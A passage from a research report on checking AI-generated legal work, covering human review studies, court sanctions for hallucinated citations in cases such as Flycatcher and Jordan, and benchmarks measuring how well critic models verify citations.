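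According to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog that quotes the study, the AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo, and nobody could use AI for the multiple-choice questions. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discusses the researchers' surprise that students who used AI early on did better later, even after losing access to it. Early AI help therefore seems to have aided understanding in this trial. However, the first memo was based on five supplied sources, so students had little chance of encountering an invented case.

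### Whether people check at all

Reviewers miss errors in passages they choose not to check. Court sanctions against lawyers who cited invented cases in filings show that some skip the check altogether, but experiments and surveys provide more evidence about why.

In a Boston University experiment reported by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some told the researchers that they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others said they had run out of time. The participants weren't lawyers, but lawyers also work to deadlines and have views about what software does well.

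Encountering fabricated citations may do more than a warning to make people check citations. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that people start checking after an AI tool has misled them. Causation could also run the other way, since students who check more citations will find more fabrications. The survey can't separate these explanations because it recruited volunteers, relied on self-reports and questioned students only once.

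In the same survey, 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt-of-court proceedings, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

Reviewers with little time take a risk if they use a model's stated confidence to decide what to check. John and colleagues also gave three AI systems 60 contract law problems and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. The systems were instructed to answer as a senior judge would and to reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence. Even so, a reviewer who skipped the answers Meta AI rated 9 or higher would have missed about 19 errors.

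None of this measures how many errors lawyers catch when they do check. A limited search found no study that planted errors in legal analysis and counted how many of them lawyers, law clerks or judges detected. The research that *From Process to Evidence* reviews does not provide this measurement either.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Liu and colleagues have already planted errors in excerpts from briefs to test AI systems, and lawyers could review the same excerpts under a realistic time limit. With 100 planted errors, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The study might still overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch, because people who know that a document contains errors probably search harder than they would during a long run of sound ones.

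### Reviewing 10,000 analyses

The total time lawyers would need to check a developer's 10,000 synthesised analyses depends mainly on how long one reading takes. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for labelling legal warrant works out at 30 to 60 minutes per prompt. The three hours per problem in PLawBench included writing the problem, so it is a high estimate for an analysis that needs fresh research.

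The table compares a single reader with the fuller protocol, in which two people read every analysis and a third reads those on which they disagree. It assumes they disagree on 20% of analyses, in line with the raw agreement of 81% to 85% in the studies above, so the fuller protocol needs 2.2 readings per analysis on average.

| Time per reading | All 10,000, one reader | All 10,000, full protocol | Sample of 400, one reader | Sample of 400, full protocol |
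|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 200 hours | 440 hours |
| 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 22,000 hours | 400 hours | 880 hours |
| 3 hours | 30,000 hours | 66,000 hours | 1,200 hours | 2,640 hours |

If each reading takes 30 to 60 minutes, the full protocol would occupy 6 to 12 lawyers for a year, assuming each works 1,800 hours. Writing the guidelines and training the lawyers would take more time. Wages vary too much between countries for a single price to be useful, but Shi and colleagues put their labour cost at over 100 yuan per problem. At that rate, 10,000 items would cost more than a million yuan.

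Reviewing a random sample is much cheaper than reviewing every analysis, but it only estimates the share that are faulty. If 40 of 400 sampled analyses are faulty, the estimated defect rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer can use this estimate to decide whether to accept the set, reject it or change the prompt that produced it. About 960 faulty analyses would remain among the 9,600 unread ones, and the sample doesn't show which they are.

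The reviewers' own errors also distort the estimate. If *r* is their recall and *f* their false alarm rate, the true defect rate is

(observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For example, reviewers who catch 80% of faulty analyses and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones will report a defect rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but would not remove this bias. To correct it, the developer needs to know both rates, *r* and *f*, and can estimate them by mixing analyses already known to be faulty or sound into the reviewers' work.

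Review also uses up time that AI saves. A 20% saving on a three-hour assignment is 36 minutes, and a 30- to 60-minute review by a second lawyer would cancel most or all of it. The students' times in the Schwarcz trial didn't include review by anyone else, so law firms that require it can expect smaller savings than the trial found.

### Expert review as the standard

The strongest reason to treat expert review as the standard is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Lawyers can judge whether a case supports an argument, which a database lookup can't. They can also notice when an analysis leaves out something important, such as the 60-day limit for cases against the government, even if every sentence in the analysis is true. When they disagree, they can explain why, which may reveal a fault in the guidelines or an unsettled question of law.

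That makes experts the best available source of labels, but their labels still contain errors. Lawyers scored only about 70% on the research questions in the Vals AI test, so a lawyer's answer can't be assumed correct. Checking an answer with its sources attached is easier than answering from scratch, so lawyers could catch well over 70% of errors when reviewing. But experts can also miss a problem with the source in front of them, as the annotator seems to have done in Hou and colleagues' bankruptcy example, where the cited case concerned a different right from the one the model described.

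Experts' preferences are even weaker evidence. *From Process to Evidence* mentions a study in which law professors compared AI answers with those of other professors and generally preferred the AI's. Those answers may have been legally sounder, but they may also have been better written, and the student trial suggests that AI improves writing more reliably than accuracy. Reviewers have less opportunity to be swayed by style when they must open each source and record whether it supports the claim than when they grade the whole analysis.

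## What do court filings show about checks that failed?

Nobody has measured how many errors lawyers catch in ordinary practice. But judges who sanction a lawyer often describe how the lawyer prepared the filing and who reviewed it, so their opinions show how particular checks failed. These opinions can't be used to estimate how often checks fail, because courts rarely write about checks that worked.

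### The Charlotin database

Most published counts of these decisions come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at HEC Paris, began in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and that he had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented. He generally leaves out cases in which AI use was only alleged. Each entry lists the party, the tool, the type of error and the penalty. Most entries for decisions from late May 2026 list no tool and mark AI use as "implied", so a few of the errors may be human.

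In June 2026, 1,116 of the 1,600 entries came from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Lee's separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had 100 entries by October, but it includes suspected and disputed cases.

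People representing themselves are responsible for about 60% of the American cases and lawyers for nearly all the rest. This doesn't show that lawyers check more carefully, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, but they also make up much of the profession, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents they file.

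How common each type of error appears depends on whether one counts errors or cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a vendor, analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Demir counts cases instead, and 933 of the 2,203 in his copy of the database (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Both the 26% and the 42% probably understate misrepresentation, because a false holding is harder to spot than an invented case.

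An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives about 720 federal and 340 state cases at the start of June 2026, although state courts hear far more cases, probably because federal decisions are easier to find. The database can't yield an error rate without a count of all AI-assisted filings. It also can't settle the disagreement between Charlotin, who thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", and Langham (2026), who calls the problem systemic in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

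### Reviews that never reached the source

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in a New York federal court, a defence lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, according to National Law Review (2026). That count doesn't measure how many false cases the AI reviews caught, because it leaves out any that were removed from earlier drafts.

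Another defendant's lawyer took two days to identify at least 13 non-existent cases and eight real ones that lacked the quoted words, according to Judge Failla's *Opinion and Order*. The lawyer who had filed the brief replied that he had given up his subscription to Casetext, a legal research service, because of its cost after Thomson Reuters merged it into Westlaw. He said his other tools "did not flag the inaccuracies", but acknowledged that they did not verify Westlaw citations. He had assumed that citations were accurate if the tools didn't flag them, but a tool can't flag a citation it can't look up.

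In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a partner at a firm of roughly 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief. Other partners reviewed the brief, as she expected, but none of them checked the citations. The lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

The opposing lawyers found that a key cited case did not exist. The firm said that an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the error to one attorney, and the lead lawyer argued that it was one citation among 58. The opposing side then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the stated point, including invented quotations and holdings. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafting partner $10,000. The court considered the most serious misconduct to be what the lawyers did after they had time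 to find and disclose the errors.

The firm's policy required anyone using AI to "meticulously review" the output, so the check fell to someone who had already trusted the text.

### Corrections that nobody checked

In a Louisiana personal injury case, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI, The Straits Times reports.

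A corrected draft contains new text, so it needs the same check as the original. Suppose a draft contains ten false quotations, a clerk catches eight, and the model replaces those eight, but a quarter of the replacements are also false. The new draft contains four false quotations, two that the clerk missed and two that the model introduced.

Checking can even introduce an error into a correct citation. While the *Flycatcher* court was considering sanctions, the same lawyer submitted a reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" on New York consumer law, with a reporter reference, 908 F.3d 49, that leads to a criminal appeal. He had cited the right *Himmelstein* case in earlier papers, and told the court the mistake was "introduced during a final verification of the citation string". If so, his check replaced a real case with a false one. Looking up the reporter reference would have shown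 the error.

### Errors that the other side missed

In *Flycatcher* and *Jordan*, the opposing lawyers did the checking that the filers had omitted. No opposing lawyer did so in *Dec v. Mullin*, an appeal the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026. The brief cited two non-existent cases and contained a false quotation. According to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the lawyer who filed it denied using AI and later admitted copying the cases from another brief, which could no longer be found.

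The false authorities supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. This may explain why the other side missed them, since a lawyer has little reason to look up authority for a rule she accepts. Opposing lawyers are probably best at catching errors on contested points. An error on an undisputed point may not affect the result, but another lawyer can copy it into the next brief, as happened here. The court only admonished the lawyer, and said that the opposing side's failure to catch the errors also gave it pause.

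In mid-2026 a federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in one case had cited non-existent cases. She also warned about local lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" for work by others.

Judges are the last check before a false statement enters a ruling, and they sometimes miss errors too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court's order that cited a non-existent decision, misidentified parties, quoted invented legislative text and relied on statements from fictitious people. Several of these errors were invented facts about the case, which the court could have caught by comparing the draft with its own file. A law clerk had used AI, and the judge said the draft should never have been docketed. The Fifth Circuit took the case away from him in October 2026.

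Court opinions can also introduce invented cases into the databases that lawyers use for checking. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his 2023 opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of that case and added links to its citations, which led to other invented cases. The publishers removed the text within a few days.

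### Specialist legal tools

Lawyers still need to read the case when they use a research tool designed for them. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris* (6th Cir. 2026) as an example of the hallucinations that retrieval-based legal systems still produce. Demir describes an October 2026 case in which someone who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

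Only 34 of the 114 cases that Pfefferkorn studied identified the AI tool used. ChatGPT appeared in 18, a Westlaw product in six and a Lexis product in three. According to The Straits Times, Charlotin's data suggests that specialist tools are more reliable, but such counts can't establish this unless we also know how much lawyers use each product.

### The duty to verify

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata* says that this gives lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and confirm that they exist and are valid. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025),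 a California appeals court likewise required lawyers to read and verify every citation personally, whatever its source.

A lawyer therefore can't meet the duty by running a brief through an AI tool or sending it to colleagues who read only the argument. Judge Failla held that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* would have violated Rule 11 even if his whole explanation were true, because he submitted cases without reading them. To punish him on her own initiative, she also had to find bad faith. He met that standard because he knew his method was very likely to produce false citations and used it anyway, according to National Law Review.

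Some courts and regulators have added or proposed more specific rules. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". According to Demir, the State Bar of California had, as of October 2026, proposed an express duty for lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, signers would state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

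These rules make the duty harder to overlook, but they don't ensure that anyone does the check. Pfefferkorn predicted in 2025 that some lawyers would certify that they understood AI's limits and then file false citations anyway. Checking is harder for self-represented parties, who usually lack access to Westlaw and Lexis, as Liu and colleagues note. Free databases can confirm many cases but omit some real ones.

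### Do sanctions deter false citations?

Langham's American figures from the Charlotin database seem to show that sanctions have failed. There were 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in less than seven months of 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All US cases | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented parties | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
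| Disciplinary referrals | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

However, the number of recorded cases depends on more than how carefully people check. It can be written as

*R* = *N* × *p* × *c*

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *p* is the share that still contain an error when filed, and *c* is the chance that someone notices the error and it ends up in the database. Sanctions are meant to reduce *p*. Worldwide, recorded cases rose eightfold in the year to June 2026. If AI-assisted filings had quadrupled and the chance of detection had doubled, *p* would not have changed at all.

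Both factors have probably risen, though nobody knows by how much. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opposing lawyers also have more reason to look for errors. In October 2026 Judge Failla awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations in *Flycatcher*, and called his investigation a service that saved the court time.

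The number of cases per quarter has since started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports declines in the second and third quarters. The drop of 27 between the first two quarters could be due to chance.

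Some of the later decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to his database, which had 1,522 cases on 30 May. Assuming an even pace through the second quarter, the November figures imply about 1,690 decisions up to 30 May, so he must have added around 170 of them later. Similar additions could remove much of the 59-case drop between the second and third quarters.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found that newer models did not always invent fewer cases, but they tested no models from 2026. More careful checking could also explain the decline, as could a shift towards misrepresented authorities, which are harder to notice.

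Comparing lawyers with self-represented parties is a rough test of whether sanctions deter. Lawyers can lose their licences and are more likely to hear about sanctions, so their share of cases should fall if sanctions work. That share fell only from 40% to 38%. This is weak evidence against a strong effect, because lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than self-represented parties' use, which would hide the effect. The comparison also ends in July, before most of the reported decline.

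The penalties may be too uncertain to deter much. In 2025, about four in five recorded cases brought no fine. The share with a monetary sanction then halved in the first part of 2026, although Langham describes a crackdown. Part of that drop is due to timing, since a court may first order a lawyer to explain the errors and impose a fine months later.

Penalties also vary widely. On 21 May 2026, Charlotin recorded two decisions about lawyers who had used ChatGPT. One had filed four false quotations, and the court disqualified the lawyer from the case and barred them from appearing before it for six months. The other had cited three invented cases and received no sanction. An Alabama lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

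Sanctions fail to stop some lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) quotes Judge Failla's finding that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded the lawyer in *Flycatcher*. Another court had already sanctioned the partner in *Jordan* for at least 12 invalid citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer submitted 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem.

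These examples exaggerate the failure, because a lawyer who starts checking after a fine doesn't appear in the records again. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, although many of the others had only a few months to reoffend.

For a better test, researchers could check random samples of Florida filings from before and after the May 2026 rule, and compare them with filings from a state that made no change. That would measure *p* directly in both states, without relying on errors that someone happened to notice. However, a rule that only requires verification might have a different effect from a fine.

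## Can a model verify citations and claims?

The AI tools that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* relied on did not verify Westlaw citations. A critic model with access to the sources can check whether an opinion supports the sentence that cites it, which a text match cannot do. How many errors a critic model catches depends on the type of error and on whether the model works from memory, is given the source or has to find it.

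### Checking a passage claim by claim

A critic model can check a passage in five steps:

1. It splits the text into claims small enough to be true or false as a whole.
2. It identifies the source for each claim, which is the cited authority for a statement of law and the case file for a fact.
3. It opens the source and finds the relevant part.
4. It decides whether that part supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
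5. It records the verdict, along with the words it relied on, so that a person can check them.

The Pruitt passage should produce these verdicts:

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pruitt's lawyer received the judgment on 9 March | Case file | Not addressed |
| Rule 4(a)(1)(A) allows 30 days | The rule | Supported |
| The 30 days run from receipt | The rule | Contradicted |
| The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in *Harlow* | None found | No source |
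| Pruitt filed within 30 days | Case file and rule | Supported |
| The court of appeals must reverse | The rule | Not addressed |

Splitting the passage's sentence about the rule into separate claims matters because the sentence is half right. A critic that judged the whole sentence at once might report partial support and miss the false starting point.

The last verdict flags the unsupported conclusion only if the critic also checks sentences without citations. The main tests of critic models start from citations, so they provide little evidence of how well critics find invented case facts or unsupported conclusions.

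### Working from memory

*LegalCiteBench* tested how well 21 models check citations without access to any source. The models scored between 41 and 76 out of 100 at finding and correcting wrong volumes, pages and reporters in a paragraph of legal analysis. Scores ranged from 67 to 96 when they had to decide whether a cited case was the right authority for a scenario and name the right one if it wasn't. No model scored above 7 when it had to supply the citations itself, so *LegalCiteBench* concludes that verifying citations is easier than generating them.

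The ranking gives some reason to doubt the verification scores. Mistral 7B, a small model, came first on the second task with 96, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 91. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. The small models are unlikely to store more case law than Claude. Their scores may partly reflect how readily they label a citation right or wrong, or how GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

McLaren and Rowe (2025) asked several chatbots about one invented case. Some flagged it as fictitious, but others wrote convincing descriptions of it, occasionally citing real cases or legislation. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates the danger of asking a chatbot whether a case exists, because a model working from memory can't reliably tell an invented case from a real one it never learned.

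### Reading the whole opinion

PARCEL, the benchmark in *When Citations Mislead?*, gives the model the full opinion. Its claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". The researchers collected 180 suitable examples from real briefs. A language model then used these as a guide to write 849 accurate claims about 85 New York Court of Appeals decisions from 2024 and 2025.

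The model then altered those claims in seven ways. It had the full text of the opinion, so it could keep to the subject and the judge's vocabulary. The finished set has 3,396 claims. The opinion supports a quarter of them, contradicts half, and does not address the rest. Seven models sorted the claims into these three groups.

| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy | Range across models |
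|---|---|---|---|
| Widens or removes a condition ("admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of") | Contradicted | 97% | 93–100% |
| Reverses the outcome | Contradicted | 96% | 91–99% |
| Swaps in another name or statute from the opinion | Contradicted | 91% | 80–98% |
| Attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Contradicted | 86% | 77–98% |
| Adds a plausible detail, such as a sentence length | Not addressed | 81% | 45–97% |
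| States that the court declined to consider an argument that never came up | Not addressed | 80% | 66–93% |
| Adds a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites | Not addressed | 72% | 24–95% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five models scored at least 90%. Across all seven, the models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of supported claims. They accepted 4.3% of contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of claims that the opinion did not address. A model can reject a contradicted claim by finding the sentence it conflicts with, but to reject an unaddressed claim, it has to conclude that nothing in the opinion addresses it.

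Much of the difficulty with added precedents comes from Llama, which was right on 24% of them. Without it, the average rises from 72% to about 83%. A rule-based check would do well here, because a program can search the opinion for the precedent's name.

The researchers examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some contained extremely subtle alterations. On others, the models seemed to rely on what they already knew about the law instead of the text. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence. PARCEL counts the answer "supported" as an error because those descriptive words don't appear in the opinion.

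A lawyer could reasonably disagree, since looking up the section of the statute would confirm the description. The dataset's standard suits a check for strict groundedness, but under the broader standard of legal warrant, the opinion and the statute together support the claim. A few of the measured errors may therefore be defensible readings. *When Citations Mislead?* also describes no systematic expert check of its labels.

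Gemini 3 Flash's lead also deserves some caution, because the model may have been judging its own phrasing. The researchers used it to extract the example parentheticals and, apparently, to write the claims.

### Reading only the cited page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests a more precise task. The model sees a passage with one citation marked and, if the citation gives a page number, only the text of that page. It must decide whether the page supports the passage. The study tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, some of them altered.

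When the citation led to a case from an unrelated document, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it led to another case cited in the same court opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. But when only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

A wrong page number is a minor fault in a brief, but it shows whether a model checks the text or only recognises the topic. One test item cited page 371 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* for a point about reading statements in context. The correct page was 364, and page 371 is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something it does not contain.

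GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, so a second hallucination could mislead a lawyer who reads only the critic's explanation. A text search would have caught many of these misses. In 92% of the missed cases where the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page.

Under a stricter prompt, the models were to look for quoted words on the page and not accept a citation just because the topic matched. The table gives some of the results for court opinions.

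| Model | Recall on wrong pages, basic prompt | Strict prompt | False alarm rate, basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

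*Is this Citation on Point?* concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, rather than better at picking out the bad ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which then flagged more than a third of the sound citations. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, which caught 15 more of every hundred wrong pages and raised one more false alarm per hundred sound citations, though it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

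Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than either of the cheaper Claude models in the test.

Some of the measured misses may not be mistakes, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of 23 citations from each source without seeing the intended answers. On average, they agreed with those answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Real recall could therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

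### Searching for the source

Liu and colleagues created LePhantomCite, a benchmark in which the system receives an excerpt from a brief and must find the sources itself. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study that Liu and colleagues checked by hand.

The researchers planted errors in half of the brief excerpts, using the five types they had found in court cases:

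- For a non-existent case, they substituted a citation to a made-up reporter.
- For a mismatched name, they took the name or the reporter reference from another real case.
- For a wrong page, they moved the page number to an earlier page of the same opinion.
- For a misquotation, they had a language model replace one or two quoted words with synonyms.
- For misrepresented content, they had the same model rewrite the stated holding so that it was wrong.

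Each non-existent or mismatched citation was changed in the same way throughout a brief, so that a checker could not spot the error by comparing two versions of it.

Liu and colleagues ran five models on the test set's 390 excerpts, with and without search. With search, a model had up to 30 steps per excerpt, in which it could look up a citation in CourtListener, read the opinion or search the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding, and after each step it marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. They also tested Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which organised the search in its own way. It had the same limit of 30 turns but could use several tools in one turn.

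| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no search | 43.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three, partly because weaker models often treated a case missing from CourtListener as fake.

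GPT-5 with search found the most errors, but Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms. Going by the published rates, GPT-5 raised about one false alarm per excerpt and Claude Code about one for every six. A lawyer who plans to read every flagged case might prefer GPT-5, while one with little time might prefer Claude Code. The two systems use different models and search procedures, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made Claude Code more precise.

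Recall also varied by type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Wrong page numbers made up only about a sixth of the errors in the test set, but about half of those that GPT-5 missed. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing page numbers in free databases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson about the same project, reports that GPT-5's recall on wrong page numbers was only 18.2%, apparently in an earlier run. Its overall recall was 82.8%, close to the later figure. Recall on wrong page numbers therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

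GPT-5 also used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and 36.7% of its misses occurred because it ran out before verifying the citation. It wasted some steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which it did in 39.7% of excerpts, often because it searched again after finding nothing instead of concluding that the case was fake. Another 30.6% of misses were reliability failures, such as stopping early, returning an answer in the wrong format or overlooking a quotation attached to a citation. A higher step limit would probably help with the misses caused by running out of steps, but not with the reliability failures.

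### Human errors in the original briefs

Liu and colleagues found more than ten human errors in the pre-2022 briefs when they reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms. One brief gave "216 F.3d 659" when the volume number should have been 276. Another misquoted a court's words "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad".

These discoveries suggest that critic models could be useful for documents that no AI helped to write. They also expose a weakness in the answer key, which relied on the original briefs being correct. Liu and colleagues added the human errors to the key, but they found them by reviewing GPT-5's flags about non-existent cases, names and quotations. Another system that flagged a human error GPT-5 had missed would still have been marked down.

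Flags about holdings were not reviewed in the same way. Lawyers sometimes overstate what a case decided, so a few of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct, and true precision may be higher than reported.

### What planted errors can show

Researchers who plant errors know which citations are wrong without searching thousands of real ones for mistakes. They can also change one thing at a time. *Is this Citation on Point?* could attribute the drop in recall to the page number because everything else in the passage stayed the same.

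But recall on planted errors will match recall on natural ones only if the two are equally hard to find. Some planted errors, such as the citations to made-up reporters, are easier to find, so GPT-5's 100% recall on non-existent cases may overstate how well it would catch natural ones. A model that misuses a real case also tends to cite one on the right subject, which makes the error harder to find than a citation swapped in from an unrelated document.

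Other planted errors are probably harder to catch than natural ones. LePhantomCite's misquotations change a word or two and keep the meaning, while language models often invent whole sentences. The invented quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO* would be easier to catch because nothing in the opinion closely matches it.

The alteration can also go wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* first tried having a language model rewrite passages so that they no longer matched their citations, but dropped the method because the model often changed text that belonged to a different citation. PARCEL and LePhantomCite both rely on model-written changes. A second expert reviewed 40 of LePhantomCite's misrepresentation labels and agreed with 95% of them.

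The 300 model-written holdings in LePhantomCite are the exception, because nobody planted their errors. They supply most of the benchmark's misrepresented content, which makes GPT-5's 83.2% recall on that type more convincing. However, they came from models released in 2023, and each has only one short statement and one citation. Since 86% are false, flagging every one would give perfect recall and high precision on this part of the test. The published results don't separate these items from the planted ones.

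Current models probably make different mistakes from the 2023 models. A better test would run the critics on unedited output from recent models after lawyers had labeled every claim.

### From excerpts to whole briefs

Half of the LePhantomCite excerpts contain two or fewer case citations, and all contain fewer than 18. The 323 briefs that Liu and colleagues first downloaded averaged about 87 distinct citations each, and the longest brief had more than a thousand.

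GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt, or roughly 4.4 per citation. At that rate, a brief with 87 citations would need nearly 400 steps. If the false alarm rate per citation also held, the lawyer would have to look into about 25 false alarms from GPT-5 or 4 from Claude Code. Precision would be lower in a brief with few real errors.

Long tasks make it harder for an agent to keep track of what it has checked. Liu and colleagues tried another agent design, Reflexion, which had trouble tracking its decisions as its list of actions grew. The written list of verdicts solved this problem for excerpts, but the researchers expect wasted steps and unreliable behaviour to get worse in briefs with many citations.

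A developer could divide a brief into excerpts and check each one separately, which would keep every task short but could remove context that the checker needs. An excerpt may contain only a short citation, such as the one to *Mohawk*, when the full citation appears pages earlier. In one test excerpt, GPT-5 worked out which case the brief probably meant. With the whole brief, it could have read the full citation.

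### Commercial citation checkers

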